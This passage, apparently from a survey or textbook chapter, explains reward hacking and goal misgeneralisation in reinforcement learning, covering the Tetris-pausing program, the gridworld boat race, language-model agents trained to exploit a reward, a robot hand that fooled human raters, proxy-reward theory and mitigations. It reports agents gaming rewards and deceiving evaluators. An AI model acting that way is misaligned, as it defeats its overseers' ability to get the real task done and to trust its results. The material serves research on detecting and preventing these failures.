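The oldest of these cases involves a search program rather than a trained agent. In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Murphy (2013) wanted to automate Nintendo games without telling the computer anything about each one. He briefly played a game while recording the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. One program looked for combinations of bytes that tended to go up during play, such as the score or Mario's position, and used these as the measure of progress. Another tried sequences of button presses in a simulated console and kept the ones that raised this measure.

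The method got through the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time. It did poorly in a karate game, because winning requires lowering the opponent's health and the measure could only register bytes that went up. It also did badly at Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program seems to have placed pieces as fast as it could, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

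The program could pause because Murphy had pressed the start button to begin the game, which put that button among the moves the program could copy. Pausing worked better in Bubble Bobble, where the program waited about a thousand frames until its search found a promising sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy thinks a paused game probably counted as modest progress because some bytes, such as the position in the music, kept rising. He disliked simply banning the start button and suggested letting the program do nothing for a turn instead. That might help in Bubble Bobble, but in Tetris the pieces would keep falling while the program waited.

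The two kinds of flaw can combine, as they did in Tetris. The program used rising byte values as a crude measure of success, and pausing the game let it avoid ever losing by that measure.

### A boat race on eight squares

These accounts all describe games that were already in use, but a small test environment lets researchers produce the problem on purpose and measure the goal separately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a miniature boat race on a track of eight squares around a wall. The four squares between the corners have arrows that point clockwise. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. The environment also keeps a progress score, hidden from the agent, that goes up for each clockwise move and down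 for each anticlockwise one.

A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. An agent can also earn 4 in eight steps by stepping onto one arrow square and back off four times. The rewards come in the same order, +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so no discount factor makes the lap's return higher. But the lap adds 8 to the record of progress, while stepping back and forth adds 0.

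In the 2017 experiments, agents trained with two standard learning algorithms went back and forth instead of racing. The 2026 paper likewise reports that an agent trained with PPO on this reward finds the trick by itself.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with language models that received the grid as text. They trained four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all four learned to step on and off one arrow. In the two largest, the reward settled at about 22 and progress ended near zero, although 50 steps of racing would have brought progress to about 50. The models had done badly on both measures before training, so training caused the gap between them. Finer credit assignment made no difference in two of the other test environments, and a bonus for varied choices made no difference in the boat race.

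Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, because the models find the back-and-forth trick at once and never try a lap. That is probably true, but a lap would hardly have raised their reward, since fifty steps of either behaviour earn 25 under the standard rewards. Çağatan and Zhao also tested a much larger model without training it on the task, and it did complete laps. It earned an average reward of 24, hardly more than the models that moved back and forth, and its progress score was 48. Training on the reward alone would therefore barely favour this model's behaviour, however thoroughly the algorithm explores.

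### What a collection of stories can prove

A single well-documented case is enough to refute a general assumption. CoastRunners, for example, showed that an agent can get a high score in a racing game without finishing the race. The cases also show how these failures happen, often in enough detail for others to look for the same flaw in another game.

These accounts don't show how often agents raise the reward without doing what their designers intended. Dharna and colleagues collected theirs by asking for stories in which an AI system had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and by approaching researchers who had already told them one. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new, and ten come from the public record. The collection leaves out agents that behaved as intended, as does the list of around 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had assembled by 2020. Both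 also leave out hacks that nobody noticed, which biases them in the other direction. The StarCraft team, for example, saw the reward rise and suspected nothing until they watched the battles.

Stories also change as people retell them. Dharna and colleagues set out to check the accuracy of their accounts, yet they call CoastRunners an Atari game, whereas OpenAI ran it through Universe, its software for training agents on many kinds of computer programs. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets. According to OpenAI, the game itself awards points for hitting them. This discrepancy affects the lesson of the case, because the fault could lie in an extra reward that the designers added or in their decision to trust the game's score.

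*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) tried to measure how often reward hacking occurs by applying an automatic detector to 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. The detector caught 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were real cases. Hacking depended strongly on how frequent the rewards were and how well they matched the true objective, so a rate measured in these environments may not hold for others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes the ability to measure reward hacking across models and tasks as still limited, and proposes adapting environments so that a program can reliably check whether an agent has used a hack.

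Training won't necessarily find a loophole in the reward. A team at EleutherAI, a research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit to study how reward hacking emerges. The team's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the behaviour was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning. The team suspects that the models it used, from the Qwen 3 family, tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another.

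### Ingenuity and move 37

The agents raised the reward, often by methods that no person had thought of, and in a human player we would call this ingenuity. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. For a researcher who wants to know whether a learning algorithm can solve hard problems, a loophole is as good as any other solution, and finding one is a sign of a powerful algorithm. They blame the specification of the task, not the algorithm. But a loophole doesn't help someone who needs the task itself done, such as stacking Lego blocks.

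The same kind of learning also produced one of the most admired moves in Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing against itself, faced the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, one of the program's creators, recalls that some thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and people now use the idea in their own games.

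Move 37 was at least as surprising as the circling boat, so surprise can't be what makes something a hack. Unlike the boat's circling, the move served the intended goal by helping DeepMind's program win at Go. The rules of Go also define a win exactly, so a reward for winning is very close to the goal itself. The gap was much larger in CoastRunners, where the boat could earn reward by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

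An agent that exploits a bug hasn't necessarily missed the point of the game either. Murphy's program once made Mario bounce off an enemy that was above him. The game counts any contact while Mario is moving downwards as stomping on the enemy, and the extra bounce carried him up to a platform that he would otherwise have missed. The programmers of Super Mario Bros. surely didn't intend this, but it got Mario further through the level, which is what Murphy wanted. The Sonic agent that slipped through walls is harder to classify. A gap in a wall is useful to somebody who wants the fastest route to the end, but Nichol and colleagues built the Sonic benchmark to measure how well agents apply what they have learned to unfamiliar levels, and those levels may not have the same gap.

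Krakovna and colleagues conclude that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from the flipped block to move 37, and that there is no objective way to tell a hack from a legitimate solution. This is because a hack is by definition something the designer didn't want, and designers often work out what they want only when they see what the agent has done. The obvious test is to ask them to judge the behaviour by watching it, but a robot hand in a 2017 experiment passed that test by only appearing to hold an object.

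## When optimising a proxy harms the intended goal, and what limits the harm

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. A low admission rate normally goes with a strong university, but a university can lower its rate without getting any better.

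The same thing happened with the score in CoastRunners, which normally goes with progress round the course. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of an imperfect reward r:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how good the result really is, s is an irrelevant feature that also earns reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α = 0.8 and both q and s lie between 0 and 1 in ordinary attempts, the reward mostly reflects q, and a perfect attempt earns at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. But if an agent finds a way to raise s to 10 while q drops to 0, it earns 0.2 × 10 = 2. The harm therefore depends on both the weight of the irrelevant feature and how far the agent can raise it.

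### Proxies that no change of policy can exploit

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected return and lowers the true one. In symbols, with J for the expected return, there must be two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent never does harm by improving its proxy return. In the paper's example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean and receives a fixed reward for each room. The table lists rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

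| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | From the kitchen alone to attic and bedroom |

A designer can sometimes leave out a room or ignore differences between rooms, as long as the omitted details together never outweigh those that remain.

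However, the two safe proxies are safe only if the robot's policy is deterministic. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it instead cleans only the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise cleans nothing, both returns are 0.5, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls.

The general reason is that returns are linear. The expected return of a policy is

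J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a)

where F_π(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Changing the reward function changes the weights R, but the return is always a weighted sum of the same visit counts. For the robot, the counts are just three probabilities, one for each room. The true return in the first row is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and the proxy return is p₁ + p₂. If all three probabilities are 0.5, for example, the robot can raise p₁ by 0.1 and lower p₃ by 0.2. This adds 0.1 to the proxy return and takes 0.1 off the true return. From any other policy whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, the robot can make the same kind of change, if necessary in smaller steps.

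A harmful change of this kind exists whenever two linear functions increase in different directions and the policy has room to move in every direction. Mathematicians call a region with such room open. The only exceptions are a reward that gives every policy the same return, which is useless for training, and a proxy return that equals the true return multiplied by a positive number plus a constant. In the second case, the two rewards rank all policies identically. (A potential-based hint passes this test because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.)

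Skalse and colleagues prove this for the set of all stochastic policies, for the set of policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, and for the set of policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state but occasionally explore. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem by considering only agents that score well on the proxy.

The result is more hopeful if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until the first pair of policies is about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, and a tie doesn't count as a reversal. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a list, which is why two rows of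 the table are safe. But this guarantee assumes that the agent never uses a policy outside the list, whereas REINFORCE and PPO adjust probabilities continuously. The guarantee also assumes that the designer already knows how the true reward ranks the policies.

The theorem also covers many harmless cases. A reversal of any size makes a proxy hackable, and so does a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which probably won't solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small reversals or count how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. They also conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. This follows from the theorem, but the theorem also implies that almost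 any pair of rewards is hackable, so the conclusion can't be used to predict how much damage to expect.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Researchers can measure the harm only in experiments where they know the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A proxy with the wrong weights measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something other than what matters, such as cars' average speed instead of their travel time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds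 only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

They trained agents on each proxy with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
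| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

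In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different strategy.

The clearest switch happened in a task where the agent controlled a car trying to merge from a side road onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the side road and never merged. Suppose there are ten cars, and merging slows all of them to 15 metres per second. If one car stops and the other nine drive at 20, the average rises to 18, but the people in the stopped car never arrive. Somebody who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen good results on both measures and had no warning of the change.

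More capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, which also earned more points for passing checkpoints. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.)

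Pan and colleagues designed the flaws in the rewards, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on their choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the patient's total expense, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Later researchers reversed the roles in the same simulator, making cost the flawed proxy and health the true goal.

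### A correlation that optimisation breaks

Optimising a proxy can harm the intended goal even when the two are correlated. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent. It was positive in nearly every case, often strongly, including cases where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Only the merging task with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

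Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

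Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. But ordinary drivers almost never stop permanently on a side road, so a correlation measured on their driving contains almost no information about what happens when a car does. An optimising agent looks for high proxy reward in any situation, including ones like this. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on five tasks, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators. In every task, the two rewards were positively correlated under the base policy, but an agent trained only on the proxy earned less true reward than the base policy.

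This definition leaves out reward functions that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also gives a threshold for harm, which hackability lacks. But the threshold depends on the base policy. If the base policy for CoastRunners steered at random and never finished a race, an agent that circled for points might do no worse than the base policy by the true measure, in which case its behaviour would not count as reward hacking.

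### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the correlation holds under ordinary behaviour, one remedy is to reward the agent for the proxy and penalise it for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much this can guarantee. With both improvements measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The term χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how differently the two policies spread their time over situations and actions. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and grows quickly if the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² = 2, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.19. If χ² = 4 for the same proxy improvement, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

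Companies that train language models on human preferences already use a penalty of this type, but it usually compares the actions that the two policies choose in each situation. Small differences in action can add up. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step can take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the situations that the agent reaches penalises this difference. The table gives the true reward under each kind of training (higher is better), with traffic and insulin in thousands.

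| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomato-watering robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with the usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
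| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks and improved on the base policy. The tomato robot beat the one trained on the true reward, which evidently had not found the best policy. But these results use the best penalty strength for each task, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A designer normally can't do this. In the pandemic task, the agent's score also stayed much closer to the base policy's than to the best possible score. The penalty discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, whether good or bad. For example, a similar penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged a Go program from playing move 37.

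### Planning for the worst reward, or trusting uncertain ones less

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation differently. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a proxy improvement P, the worst possible true improvement is

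rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

In the example above, this formula gives 0.20 for χ² = 2 and −0.24 for χ² = 4. It crosses zero at the same point as the other formula, so it guarantees an improvement only when the other does. But it is more exact, and the agent can train on it directly.

Liu and colleagues then drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range of correlations, their agents had a higher average reward than those trained with Laidlaw's penalty, and the reward varied less. On the actual true reward, the two methods performed about equally. Part of the weakness of Laidlaw's method came from its implementation. It uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and training that network more was enough to reduce the time agents spent in situations the base policy never reaches.

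The main difficulty is that a designer has to guess the correlation r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. If the base policy never visits a situation, the correlation doesn't limit how bad that situation might be, and an agent that guards against this possibility may become too cautious to be useful. To reduce this caution, they also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This helped when the list of features was right, but the advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature that the agent had not seen in training.

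A designer may also have evidence about which rewards to distrust. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several value estimates from different random starting points and collects several ratings of each action. The method gives a reward less weight when the estimates or the ratings disagree. In small grid environments, it cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with standard algorithms, and it kept working when Singha added noise to the ratings.

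The ratings came from simulated annotators, though, and the method assumes that wrong rewards are also uncertain. The coin that reappears on square 1 is a counterexample because its reward is always exactly 1, every annotator who reads the reward function will agree on that, and the value estimates will move closer together as the agent keeps collecting it.

### Forbidding the known loopholes

The cleaning robot that covered dirt with rugs had a loophole that its designer could name, so Osei charged it for using that loophole. The robot paid a cost of 1 each time it covered a patch of dirt, and 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. With these costs, every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has either gone to the bin or incurred a cost, so over an episode

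increase in the sensor's count = patches delivered + total cost

Therefore, if the training software ended the episode or blocked the relevant actions once the cost reached a cap K, the number of patches delivered would be at most K below the increase in the sensor's count in every episode, not just on average.

Osei proved this guarantee but did not train an agent under such a cap. The experiment instead subtracted 2 from the reward for each unit of cost. The trained robot no longer covered any dirt. It delivered two of the four patches, up from none, and was still holding a third patch when the run ended. Recordings of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch, also contributed to this result. In an earlier version of the experiment, the software gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the robot trained without the penalty.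 The experiment used only one room layout.

The exact equation depends on there being only a few ways to make dirt disappear, and on Osei knowing all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints in general move the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints. A designer who wrote the reward without remembering that the robot could cover dirt could forget it again when listing the forbidden actions.

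### Learning the reward from comparisons

Instead of writing a formula, a designer can ask people to choose between examples of an agent's behaviour. The agent starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a total reward R that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

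probability of choosing A over B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

For example, if the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73%. The agent trains on the reward model's output while people compare new clips. In 2017, researchers used this method with about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The same project produced the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object. According to Dharna and colleagues, the people judging the clips saw only one camera's view. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen and was much easier than a real one. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

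That fix was possible because somebody noticed the trick. The reward model correctly predicted which clips people would choose, but the view on camera was itself a proxy for a successful grasp. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same view and agreed with one another.

A reward model can also mispredict which behaviour people would prefer. Pan and colleagues mention earlier Atari experiments in which the reward model stopped learning while the agent continued, and the agent reached a high predicted score but a low real one. New comparisons of the agent's current behaviour can correct such errors, but they can't supply information missing from the clips.

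### How experts write rewards

Most designers still write the reward by hand, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. To see how well this works, they also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a small task.

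The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function by picking four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares one participant's choice with the true measure.

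| State | True measure | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink for ever and never eat, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of how pleasant each state is. This is because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 0.3 at every step. If it goes to eat, it will soon become thirsty and have to walk back at −1 per step.

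According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the participants at some point described ranking states like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions had a best policy that did the task properly. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of participants had misstated the task.

Many participants had also fitted the reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. For 15 of them (68%), an abandoned reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant's abandoned reward scored 138,092 with a variant of DQN, while the submitted one scored 1,031.

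In a larger computer experiment with a similar result, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning did the task with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward function that works well in one researcher's tests may therefore fail when another researcher changes a setting.

Participants had only an hour, and a team working on a real product would probably catch some of these mistakes. But this task was far simpler than driving a car, and 97% of participants added hints even though they could have copied the true measure (0, 0, 1, 1), which all the available algorithms could learn from.

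### Checking a reward before and during training

W. Bradley Knox, who worked on that study, collects several checks for designers in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Knox considers the most powerful to be writing down a few complete attempts, ranking them by preference, and checking whether their returns give the same order. For example, nearly everyone would rather leave a self-driving car parked than have it crash halfway to its destination. If the car gets +1 for each stretch of road and −1 for a crash, driving four stretches and then crashing returns 3, while staying parked returns 0. Knox and colleagues applied this test to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

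A reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats staying parked. Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the chance of a crash is one in six. Knox converts this break-even point into kilometres driven per collision, which a designer can compare with the record of human drivers.

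Knox also advises choosing rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If each step before the goal gives −1, the return is the negative of the time taken. If a win gives 1 and any other outcome gives 0, the expected return is the probability of winning. If each step towards the goal gives +1, the return is the number of such steps, and a designer who describes it that way may notice that the agent has no reason to arrive. The designer should also check how the learning algorithm changes the reward. If a crash gives −1,000,000 and arriving gives 1, an algorithm that clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as DQN did for Atari games, will treat the two as equally important.

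Knox recommends keeping hints in a separate function and, during training, plotting the true return next to the return with hints. If the return with hints keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent has found a way to exploit the hints. This takes little extra work when the true measure is easy to compute. The Mario package, for example, already reports separately from the reward whether Mario reached the flag. Yet Knox's team studied in detail eight papers on autonomous driving that used hints, and none of them described the hints separately from the true reward.

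For other tasks, the true measure may be hard to obtain or unavailable during training. Pan and colleagues tried to do without it by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent and flagging large differences. They tested several detectors of this kind on five sets of agents, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one set, compared with 50% for guessing.

A separate record of the true measure also loses some of its value if the designer uses it to make choices. Someone who trains 50 agents and keeps the one with the best true score has also selected for any luck or loophole that raised that score. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strengths by comparing true rewards, which is one reason to expect somewhat weaker results when a designer can't see the true reward.

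## When the reward is right and the agent learns a different goal

In Sonic, the designers wanted agents to get through levels and used the position of the level's end in the reward as a proxy. In CoinRun, the reward function was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The agent still learned a proxy, which was to run to the end of the level.

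Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. The agent then gets a low reward, whereas an agent that hacks its reward gets a high one without achieving the intended goal. Designers can therefore detect misgeneralisation by measuring reward, but only if they test the agent in a situation where the two goals require different behaviour.

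### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The agent saw only pixels. As in the original game, only the coin earned a reward (here 10), and it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

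An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so a success rate means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their trained agent missed it somewhat less often, which suggests that seeing the coin had a small effect. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

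Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained *CoinRun* agent with a cruder baseline, a script that chose at random between running right and two diagonal moves to the right. On 50,000 levels with the coin moved, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the script 55.50%. The script did nothing to avoid monsters or lava, so even this small lead may come from the agent staying alive longer. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

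More varied training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every training level, which was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in a level.

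Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's policy and its critic, which estimates values, had learned different proxies. The policy had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall at the end of the level. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there, but the agent ran through all 114 times it reached the wall.

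### Why the reward could not settle it

If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin's usual spot, whether or not a coin lay there, the agent would have received the same reward of 10 at the same moment in every training level. PPO learns from observations, actions and rewards, so with the same random numbers it would have produced the same trained network. More training on these levels could not have helped, because both rewards fit the data equally well.

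*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals fit the training environment equally well, an agent trained there may end up pursuing the wrong one, though it could also learn the intended one. Which goal it learns depends on the learner's inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when the proxy is easier to detect than the intended goal or when the agent encounters it more often.

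The five-square level has the same ambiguity. Three descriptions fitted the trained policy: it goes to the flag, it goes to square 4, or it always goes right. We can tell them apart with one new level, a row of seven squares numbered 0 to 6, where the agent starts on square 5 and the flag is on square 1.

| Description | Return in training | Behaviour in the new level | Return there |
|---|---|---|---|
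| Goes to the flag | 7.29 | Walks left to square 1 | 7.29 |
| Goes to square 4 | 7.29 | Takes one step left and stays near there | 0 |
| Always goes right | 7.29 | Walks to square 6 and stays there | 0 |

A table of Q-values has no trained entry for square 5, so it does not determine what the agent does there. But a neural network produces an action for any input, including inputs the reward function never scored during training.

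### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other settings. In a maze game, they always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they moved it afterward, the agent still went to the corner. In other training runs, they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, so going to the exact corner didn't always earn the reward. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn a proxy goal even if pursuing it sometimes fails to earn the reward during training.

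In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked the way. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, though it could not have learned from its training that shape mattered more than colour.

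In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found that an apparent preference for colour over shape can depend on which colour channel an agent uses to detect its goal. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either one. If it relies on red, a green line is hard for it to detect, and it should choose a yellow gem instead. When the researchers offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training runs differed only in their random seeds. In a further set of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at mazes.

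In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black diamond, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Some agents were trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. The choices were systematic enough that a single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. A designer who knows only the latest reward function may therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

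The last of Langosco's settings was a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, and an agent could do very well by hunting for keys and opening chests along the way. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still tended to collect them all before it opened the remaining chests. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. During training, the agent had needed keys to earn the reward and had encountered them before the reward arrived.

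### How much variety is enough

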